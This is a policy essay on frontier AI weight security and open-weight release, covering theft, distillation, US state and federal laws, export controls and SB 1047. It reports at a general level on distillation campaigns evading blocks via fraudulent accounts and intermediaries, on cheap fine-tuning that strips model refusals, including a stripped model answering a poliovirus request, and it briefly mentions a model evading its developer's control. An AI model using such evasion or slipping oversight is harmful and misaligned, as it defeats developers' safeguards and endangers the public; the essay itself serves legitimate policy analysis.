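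For many criminals, an open model is a good substitute for a stolen one. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Firefox, whose developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, so a criminal who wants to make these attacks has no reason to steal a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

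Securing closed models, then, mostly delays criminals. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is enough to repair a good deal of software if defenders start at once. AISI cautions that its results cover only hacking, and a few months would help much less against biological threats.

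The delay also depends on what open-weight developers decide to publish. If they held back models with a particular dangerous ability, the delay for that ability would grow, and preventing theft would again be worth more.

A rival state has more to gain from a short lead, which it might use for espionage or to build its own next model sooner. The Chinese government could presumably get a strong model from a Chinese company whether or not the public can download it. So the relevant lag for China is the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers, which CAISI estimated at about eight months in the spring of 2026. If the state wants an American model that was never released, public benchmarks can't show how far behind the open alternatives are. A Chinese model could also be a threat without being published. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous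 model might be one that China trains in secret for its army.

When open models are close behind closed ones, keeping criminals out (SL3) loses much of its benefit, but keeping states out (SL4 and SL5) retains most of it. The case for the most expensive security measures therefore depends largely on rivalry between states.

### Distillation goes around weight security

Even if a closed model's weights were perfectly secure, a competitor could still distill it by training on its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them.

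American companies report that Chinese developers collect these on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign.

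According to the joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, developers get around attempts to block them by spreading requests over several cloud providers and resellers, switching automatically when one route closes, and hiding their location through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". A company can look for suspicious accounts on its own service, but developers can also buy records of other customers' conversations with the model, which is a harder problem because the buyer never needs an account (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

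How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is much less certain than whether it happens. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public disclosures do not measure its effect across China's AI sector. A count of exchanges measures effort but is weak evidence of how much a model improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

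The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI would distill American models even if this helped only a little, and that its model K3 may be no better than one would expect from its size. A preliminary estimate puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Moonshot AI attributes K3's performance to changes in design and training, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability.

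Fable 5 also came out only about five weeks before K3. If the agencies' allegation about Fable 5 is right, data from it could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but it can hardly account for the months of work before that. Older Claude models might have contributed to that earlier work.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusation, since distillation passes on some abilities better than others. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for cyberattacks, which would leave few good examples to copy. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot AI had put less work into its hacking ability, so the results are weak evidence.

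If distillation does shorten the lag, it reduces L and so makes preventing the theft of any model on sale less valuable. Companies' defences against distillation, such as checking who their customers are and hiding the model's reasoning, are separate from weight security and inconvenience some honest users. Distillers can't collect answers from a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. Outsiders who want that model's abilities have to develop them independently or steal the weights, so securing its weights keeps most of its value however close behind the open models are.

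## How current laws treat unpublished and published weights

A duty to secure weights conflicts directly with open release only if it covers weights that a developer has published or wants to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that include such a duty, and all three limit it to "unreleased model weights". A federal bill from July 2026 limits its duty to "nonpublic" weights. None of the four texts bans open release, but they all attach duties to it, and the federal bill would also let the government halt a release in an emergency.

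### The security clause in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

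The law therefore requires a security plan but sets no security standard. A company could adopt RAND's SL2, or write a plan that mentions no level, and comply as long as it followed the plan. The law is still useful because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Companies may redact details to protect their security, so the public may not be able to tell how good a plan is.

New York and Illinois copied the clause almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one regulatory template. New York's RAISE Act, in its present form (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a description "in detail" and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an outside firm, the first such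 requirement in US law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor can read the unredacted plan and checks whether the company has followed it, but does not have to judge whether the plan is strong enough.

| Law | Signed | Security plan required from | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
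| RAISE Act (New York) | 27 March 2026, as amended | 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California date follows from the state's usual practice of starting new laws in the January after they are signed, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* describes. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the New York signing date. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duty to have a security plan starts a year later.

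None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The word most naturally describes the weights themselves, since each law defines "model weight" as a term of its own. But it could also describe the model the weights belong to. A closed model's weights would then lose protection as soon as customers could use the model, because the same laws make developers report a "release date" for any new model they offer to others. That would leave out many of the models most worth stealing. The federal bill avoids this ambiguity by using the word "nonpublic" instead.

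The word "unauthorized" also protects open release. A developer that posts its own weights has authorized the transfer, so the clause would not forbid this even without the word "unreleased". In effect, the three states treat theft as wrong because the owner did not consent. The security clause does not address the concerns of people who want weight security because they fear misuse or a rival country.

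These laws still require an open-weight developer to protect some weights. Before release, it must follow its plan for protecting the checkpoints and the finished model. After release, the plan still applies to any version the developer keeps back, such as one it fine-tuned maliciously for testing. A project that posts every checkpoint during training can also comply, because a checkpoint is no longer unreleased once it is posted. But the clause does not require a developer to protect the integrity of the published files, for example by signing the release or securing the official download page. Someone who tampered with that page could reach a great many users.

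### What a developer must do when it publishes

Each state law defines "deploy" broadly enough to include letting outsiders copy or modify a frontier model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators, but it does not need anyone's approval to deploy the model.

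A large developer's framework must also explain how the developer weighs these assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could conclude that publishing a very capable model is acceptable. But the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company might break them if it claimed that trained refusals made its published model safe while knowing that users could remove those refusals cheaply.

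Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish the basic report, but not a security plan or risk summaries, and in New York and Illinois the fines for a missing report apply only to large developers. A company with modest revenue could therefore publish a very capable model with little more than a basic report on its website. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

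These laws mostly don't cover people who modify a published model. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computation that the person "has used, or intends to use". Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals on a few rented accelerators uses far less than the threshold of 10^26 operations. That person can repost the altered model without filing anything, though other laws may apply to what people do with it.

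The duty to report may also fail to cover the publication of weights when a developer first offers the model as a service. Moonshot AI, for example, launched Kimi K3 as a service and promised to publish the weights 11 days after the launch. Under the state laws, a developer that does this must report at launch, but must report again only if it later deploys "a substantially modified version" of the model. Unchanged weights hardly fit that description. Yet publication is the more consequential step, because the developer cannot undo it.

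It is unclear whether state law applies to Moonshot AI. New York's law covers models that developers deploy at least partly in New York, which could include a Chinese model that New Yorkers download. Even if it does, collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

After publication, the developer has to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. These incidents include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency copied a closed model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under this heading. For published models, the more relevant kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer that cannot see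 how people use its model might first learn of such harm from the news.

Some clauses fit hosted models better than downloaded ones. SB 315 requires a large developer to keep its unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A developer can end a hosted model's deployment by switching the model off. If the weights are public, deployment might end when the developer takes down its own download page, or it might never end.

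### New York's repealed limit on deployment

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, could have blocked open release. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from serious criminal conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

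This rule applied to closed and open models alike, but it would probably have been harder for open-weight developers to satisfy. A company that kept its weights private could have pointed to its filters, its monitoring and its ability to withdraw the service. A company that released the weights of an equally dangerous model would have had to show that the model was reasonably safe without any of these, including after users had fine-tuned it.

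The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the whole original article with one that contains no limit on deployment. It also narrowed which incidents involving model weights must be reported. Under the earlier version, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, these included the "compromise or release of model weights" when there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The new text drops "release" and requires actual death or injury. The penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

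New York considered a rule about dangerous models in general but settled for one about disclosure, so developers again decide whether to publish their weights.

### How the FRONTIER Act would go further

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. The bill borrows much of its wording from the state laws and would largely displace them by barring states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists all three state laws as targets.

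The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold but defines its tiers differently. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition could cover an open-weight developer that has raised and spent a great deal but earns little because it gives its models away. Such a company might fall below the states' threshold of $500 million in one year.

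Large developers would need a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", which is similar to what the state laws require. Within 180 days, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also have to issue minimum requirements for every part of the framework. These could include a security standard, which the state laws do not set, such as SL3 for the strongest models. A standard issued under the cybersecurity clause could cover only nonpublic weights.

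The framework also covers how the developer decides "whether to deploy" a model, and the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for that too. The bill does not specify how demanding these could be. If they required developers to promise not to deploy certain models without safeguards that users cannot remove, they would in effect limit open release, because developers must comply with their own frameworks. A court might find that such a requirement exceeded the Under Secretary's power to regulate documents.

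#### When a published model counts as breached

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident omits the word "nonpublic." It covers any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. For closed models, this would fix the weakness in the state laws, because a theft alone would be reportable.

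For published models, whether a modification is a reportable incident depends on what "unauthorized" means. If the licence lets anyone modify the weights, ordinary fine-tuning is authorised and isn't an incident. If the licence forbids users to remove safeguards and a hobbyist announces that he has removed them, the developer could have an unauthorised modification to report. Such fine-tuning is common, so a strict licence could produce many pointless reports, and developers could avoid them by writing looser licences.

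Adding "nonpublic" to the definition would solve this problem, but it would also exclude an attack that replaced the official file on a developer's download page, which officials would certainly want to know about. A better amendment would cover both unauthorised access to nonpublic weights and tampering with the copies that the developer distributes. "Loss of control" of a model, another kind of incident, needs attention because the bill does not define it. The term presumably refers to a model that evades its developer or user, but in ordinary language it could also describe any open-weight release, since the developer gives up control of the model that day.

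#### Publication as a "substantial modification"

The bill would close the gap that the state laws leave when a developer first sells access to a model and later releases its weights. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a risk assessment necessary, and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. A company that had already sold access to a model would therefore normally have to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights. The report would cover each assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's framework, with the results. The Under Secretary would set criteria for which modifications count as substantial.

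Publication could have further consequences for "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. The assessor could recommend changes but could not block a release. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

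#### Whether existing open models lower the risk

Developers' risk assessments depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The definition in all four texts covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, but only if that information is available "from a source other than a foundation model", the legal term for a general-purpose AI model. So a developer may discount a recipe that its model could repeat from a textbook, but not one that people could otherwise get only from another model, such as Kimi K3.

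This is a stricter baseline than marginal risk, which takes existing models into account. It stops developers from ignoring small added risks that build up over many releases. But it could also require a developer to report a catastrophic risk from a model that gives criminals nothing new. In the states, this affects only what large developers assess and disclose.

The FRONTIER Act changes another part of the definition. The state laws count "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill adds cyber weapons and counts only "assistance that is not publicly available". Help from a model that anyone can download is arguably publicly available. On that reading, a new model would create this kind of weapons risk only if it offered more help than existing open models. But the exclusion for information specifically leaves out other models, which suggests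 that the drafters did not want help from them to count as public. Congress should settle the question, because the bill's emergency powers rest on the same definition.

### Emergency orders and copies already in other hands

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, its deployment or its internal use if that activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could let a company keep selling access to a model while forbidding it to publish the weights.

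If a developer launched a model as a service and planned to release the weights 11 days later, as Moonshot AI did, the Secretary could serve a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. Once served, the company would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the Secretary could delay the release for up to 135 days before having to make a new finding. That delay, about four and a half months, is close to the average time open models have recently taken to match closed ones.

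If the weights are already public, the order can do much less. It binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, plus anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. A person who has already downloaded the model and runs it independently is in none of these groups. The bill does not require such people to delete their copies, or websites to remove the weights.

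The bill's next paragraph widens the set of models an order covers without adding to the people the order binds. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also "applies to" any model that someone makes by modifying the named model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it or merging it with another, and to later models trained largely on the named model's outputs, which covers distillation. A developer therefore could not escape an order by fine-tuning its suspended model and renaming it. An unconnected hobbyist's altered copy would also be a covered model, but the hobbyist would have no duty to obey the order.

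It is harder to say whether an order would bind hosting companies. A website that kept the developer's official page online after learning of an order might well be acting in concert with the developer, but one that hosted a copy from an unrelated user probably would not be. The Secretary might have another way to act against large cloud companies that have trained their own frontier models, because the bill allows orders against "a frontier developer's" deployment of "a frontier model" and does not require the developer to have made that model. This would not apply to a hosting company that had never trained a frontier model.

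Those the order does bind face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. These penalties give a developer strong reasons to obey before release and to take down its own copies afterwards, but they cannot recover copies that other people hold.

### Export controls before and after publication

The US government has already used a different power to stop the use of frontier models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to say it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Both models returned on 1 July.

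The order was effective because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, and no customer had a copy. It is debatable whether a foreigner who sends a question to an American server receives an "export", since the weights never leave the server. But Anthropic complied, which cut off users everywhere.

An order like this would face a legal obstacle if the weights were published. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting civilian technology with military uses, generally do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through an open website. A licence requirement like the one Anthropic received applies to items that the regulations cover. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, since withdrawn, also did not restrict published weights. Weights released under a licence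 that limits redistribution might not qualify for the exclusion, so developers cannot assume that every model called "open" is exempt.

Commerce could try to narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it did in a 2020 rule that kept control over certain computer files for making guns, even when people post them online. A similar exception for model weights could require American developers to apply for a licence before uploading them.

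However, a new regulation would not solve the practical problem that downloaded weights cannot be recalled. If Commerce had sent its June letter to a developer whose models people had already downloaded, the developer could have closed its own service and removed its own files, but users in London or Beijing would have kept using their copies. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A developer is no longer a chokepoint once it has published its weights. An impatient developer might even publish early to put its model beyond the reach of an order.

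The FRONTIER Act would partly restrict this use of export law. Federal officials, including the president, could use only Section 8 to limit a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still use the export rules to limit a model for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a rival's army.

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs, which is the kind of access the American order cut off. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

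The exemption protects models that Chinese companies have already published, but it may not cover the first release of a new one. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests a developer could need a licence before it publishes a model that uses a listed technology. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The commerce ministry has said most AI technology will stay freely exportable. If the final rules slowed new releases, open models could fall further behind closed ones everywhere, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

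### Duties before, at and after publication

The table lists the main duties of a large developer that intends to publish a frontier model. The last two rows apply only to technology that the export rules control.

| Law or proposal | Before publication | At publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Follow a published plan for securing unreleased weights and deciding whether to deploy | Publish a report with risk summaries if the model is new or substantially modified | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
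| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Register with the state and follow a published security and deployment plan | Publish a report with risk summaries if the model is new or substantially modified | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Register with the state; from 2028, follow a published plan and pass it to a yearly auditor | Publish a report with risk summaries if the model is new or substantially modified | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
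| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Register, undergo yearly audits and meet federal minimum requirements; obey any emergency order against release | Publish a risk report, normally even if the model was already on sale | Report unauthorised access or modification within 72 hours, even without injury; obey emergency orders, which do not bind independent holders of copies |
| US export rules | Obtain a licence if Commerce requires one | No general duty to seek permission to publish | No licence needed for weights that are freely available |
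| China's draft controls | Obtain a licence for listed technology, with a simpler procedure for open source | A first release may need that licence | Exempt once the technology is public |

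## How a security rule can turn into a limit on release

The state laws on frontier models require developers to secure only unreleased weights, so the duty ends when a developer publishes them. Supporters of open weights worry that this limit will not last. Legislators might decide that a model too dangerous to let anyone steal is also too dangerous to publish. They might also restrict publication, perhaps unintentionally, by writing a security duty that developers cannot meet once the weights are public.

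### The argument from theft to publication

People who want both strong security and limits on open release can argue that anyone who accepts the case for security must accept the limits too. For a given model, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone stole this model's weights, dangerous people would have the model, and that would be a catastrophe.
2. Publishing the weights would give the model to the same people.
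3. If a government should prevent an outcome when theft would cause it, it should also prevent that outcome when publication would cause it.
4. Therefore, the government should prevent the publication of this model.

It is hard to deny that publishing a model's weights makes them available to the same people a theft would. Some of those people may lack the hardware to run a large model, but they would also lack it after a theft. The serious replies concern why theft is bad and whether publication brings benefits that theft does not.

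One reply is that publication, unlike a secret theft, also gives the model to defenders. This challenges the third premise, since a government may tolerate a harm that comes with a larger benefit. But many defenders can already use a closed model through its developer's service. Publication extends access only to those who can't, for example because they must keep their data on their own machines or because a government has cut off their access, as happened to users outside the United States in June 2026.

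Another reply is that theft harms a country by giving one rival an exclusive advantage, which publication would remove. This is right if the worry is a secret weapon that nobody else can study, but not if the worry is a lost lead. If American officials value a model because China has nothing as good, publishing it ends that lead just as a Chinese theft would, and also ends the American lead over every other rival.

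A theft may also cause only commercial harm. A company that publishes its own model has chosen to accept that loss, so the government has no reason to stop the release.

Preventing a model's publication is worthwhile only if the harm that dangerous people would do with it exceeds the benefit to everyone else. The harm from a theft also includes the owner's commercial loss and any advantage the thief gets from being the only outsider with the model. These can be large even when dangerous people could do little harm with the published model, so a developer can sensibly spend a great deal on guarding a model that it plans to publish next month.

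| Reason for wanting security | Does publication cause the same harm? | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals could misuse the model | Yes, and more of them would have it | Yes, if the harm exceeds the benefit to defenders and other users |
| A rival state would catch up | Yes, if the rival has nothing as good | Yes, for as long as the lead lasts |
| A rival state would have a secret advantage | No, because everyone would have the model | No |
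| The owner would lose its investment | No, because the owner has consented | No |

Even when a security rule is meant to prevent misuse, the argument for extending it to a limit on release applies only to some models. It is strongest for a model that could give a small group decisive help with a biological weapon, because defences are slow to prepare. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, it mostly supports delaying release while defenders make repairs. It fails for a model that gives criminals no more help than they can already get, because neither the theft nor the release of that model would be a catastrophe.

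*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides national AI policy into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, and places the protection of model weights under nonproliferation. The aim of nonproliferation is to keep "weaponizable AI capabilities" away from rogue actors, which the paper defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper sees "unsecured or open-weight AI" as a source of the same danger, in effect claiming that stolen and published weights reach the same people. A limit on release follows from this aim, but only for models above a certain level of danger, since most models are not weapons.

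Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. Their case against publishing dangerous weights therefore doesn't depend on keeping America ahead of China. They also argue that all nations share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. If so, China would have its own reason not to publish a model useful for making a pathogen.

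They would also track and restrict the advanced chips that AI needs. If these controls worked perfectly, terrorists could download a large model but not run it, which would weaken the case for limiting publication. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and anyone can rent them. A control strict enough to stop a small group from renting 64 accelerators would affect many ordinary businesses.

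Someone who wants model weights secured because of rivalry with China may even favour publishing more models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese developers have become the world's default suppliers of open-weight models. An official who regrets this might want American companies to publish strong models of their own but guard the few that are well ahead of anything in China. Whether these two policies conflict depends on how far ahead a model is when its developer wants to publish it.

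### SB 1047 and the copies a developer cannot control

A bill can limit the publication of model weights if it gives developers a duty that only the holder of a closed model can carry out. Open-source developers said California's SB 1047 would do this. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

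The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore have applied to the next generation of open models but not to existing ones.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay by an open-source developer, describes the bill as having two stated goals, that nobody should release a large model before confirming it is safe and that open source should continue to thrive. The dispute was over whether the bill's clauses allowed both.

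#### Shutting down every copy

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of its model, which early versions of the bill defined as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives. A developer can do this only if it has kept the weights to itself. Read literally, the clause would have made it illegal to publish the weights of any covered model, although it did not mention publication.

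Wiener replied that he had never intended this. The legislature removed the clearest conflict between the bill and open release by amending the definition to cover only the models and derivatives that the developer controls. A developer that had published its weights would still have needed the ability to shut down its own hosted service and any unreleased versions, but not copies held by others.

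Objections to a "kill switch" remained because a separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain customers used to train or run models. A business running a downloaded model on rented machines might still worry that someone could turn it off. But the clause affected only where people could run a large open model, and the developer could still publish it.

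#### Preventing unsafe modification

The bill's security clause required developers to protect covered models against unauthorised access, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications", such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. This was a problem for developers that publish their weights, because closed developers prevent most such changes by keeping the weights secret.

The amended clause applied to "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". A court could read "controlled by the developer" as describing both the model and its derivatives, so that the duty would not cover published copies. If the court read the phrase as describing only the derivatives, the developer would still have to prevent unsafe changes to any copy of the original model, including published ones. The amendment to the shutdown clause suggests that legislators meant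 the narrower duty, but a developer about to spend $100 million would have preferred the text to say so explicitly.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published the year before SB 1047, explains why a duty to prevent misuse alarms open-source developers. It compares a general-purpose model to a computer, since nobody could design a computer that can never be used to send a blackmail threat. A developer can restrict a service built on the model, but anyone who has the full model can use it for anything it is capable of. On this view, a rule that requires a guarantee against misuse forbids publishing the model, even if lawmakers don't intend it to.

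SB 1047's final standard was "reasonable care", not a guarantee, and it replaced an earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance". A developer that tested versions of its model without safeguards and found them harmless enough to publish could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. But if those versions gave serious help with a weapon, it is hard to see what precaution would have counted as reasonable care once the weights were public.

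MacCarthy questions whether removable safeguards distinguish open models, since people can also remove closed models' safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. But a closed model's developer can still respond to abuse by withdrawing the service. MacCarthy also reports that a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, answered when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The anecdote doesn't show whether the answer was correct or more useful than a textbook, but it does show that a model's refusals in testing reveal little about how the versions people later run will behave.

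#### Responsibility for other people's versions

SB 1047 would have made the original developer mostly responsible if someone modified a published model and the new version caused a disaster. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, points out that most open models are derivatives of other models, and that the people who made those derivatives would have had no duties under the bill. If they had started from a large Llama model, Meta would have been responsible for the derivative's safety.

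This arrangement would have let hobbyists and small companies keep fine-tuning without filing anything, but the few companies that could afford to train the original models would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. Amendments then limited the arrangement. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computation, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken over the duties. A criminal who spent $10,000 on removing a model's refusals would have been far below that threshold, so the original developer's assessment would still have had to allow for such cheap changes.

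A commentary from the research institute LawAI argues that an earlier version of the bill was too lenient because it protected developers who claimed an exemption for a model they reasonably but wrongly believed to lack dangerous abilities. It says developers should instead be liable for the harm their systems cause, even if nobody could have foreseen the dangerous ability, because developers understand the risks best and liability would give them a reason to reduce those risks.

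Even without a ban, liability can discourage publishing a model's weights more than it discourages selling access to the model. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling $500 million of damage, so the expected liability is $500,000. A company that sells access can recover this from its customers, and can change or withdraw the model after a first incident. An open-weight developer earns nothing from most of the people who use its model and can't recall it, so it might decide not to publish even if the public would gain far more than $500,000.

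Without liability, by contrast, open-weight developers do not pay for most of the harm their models enable, so some may publish models that do more harm than good. A legislature could limit liability to harms the developer could have found by testing modified versions of its model before release. Developers would then have a reason to test properly, but would not have to insure against everything anyone might do with their models.

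#### What the amendments left in dispute

Even with these amendments, SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Such harms included mass casualties from certain weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The rule would have explicitly limited release, like the one New York later passed and repealed, and open-weight developers would have found it harder to satisfy for the same reasons.

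Opponents and supporters disagreed about what this rule would do in practice. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* counts the bill among "de-facto bans on open research and publishing" and proposes a federal law to stop states from passing others like it. That phrase fairly describes what the early shutdown clause might have done to covered models. It is much less accurate for the final text, which would have let a developer publish a model of any size after a careful assessment found no unreasonable risk. The remaining disagreement was over how confident a developer could be in an assessment it might have to defend in court years later, after a disaster.

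The open-source developer's essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, proposes a different solution, regulating the deployment of AI systems but not the release of models. It distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4o, from an application built on it, such as ChatGPT. Under such a law, a company that used a model to screen job applicants or control a power station would have to show that its system was safe, but anyone could still publish weights. The essay argues that this would protect open source without reducing safety. That may be true for accidents in commercial products, but a terrorist who runs a model in private wouldn't register an application, so the proposal does little for people whose main fear is misuse.

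Newsom's veto did not settle these issues. He objected mainly that the bill, by regulating models based on their size and cost, could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. When California returned to the subject in SB 53, it dropped both the shutdown duty and the limit on release.

### Permission before release

Approval rules limit publication more directly, because a developer may not release a model until an official agrees. A blocking power lets the developer go ahead unless an official acts. So when the government is slow, short of staff or undecided, the model stays unreleased under an approval rule but can be released under a blocking power.

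The difference matters more for open weights, because officials can later restrict a hosted service they approved by mistake, but they cannot undo the publication of weights. Even if the law set the same standard for both, a cautious official would want stronger evidence before approving publication, so an open-weight developer would probably wait longer for approval.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of these rules:

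| Proposal | What a developer must do | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Submit models above a compute threshold for government testing before offering them | Release may not come before testing |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Block the release, subject to a challenge in federal court |
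| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Obtain approval before release | Withhold approval |

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the 2025 bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would run the tests and developers above the threshold could not opt out. A testing requirement is milder than an approval requirement if developers may publish regardless of the result. But they would still have to wait for the government to finish testing before they could publish, however long that took.

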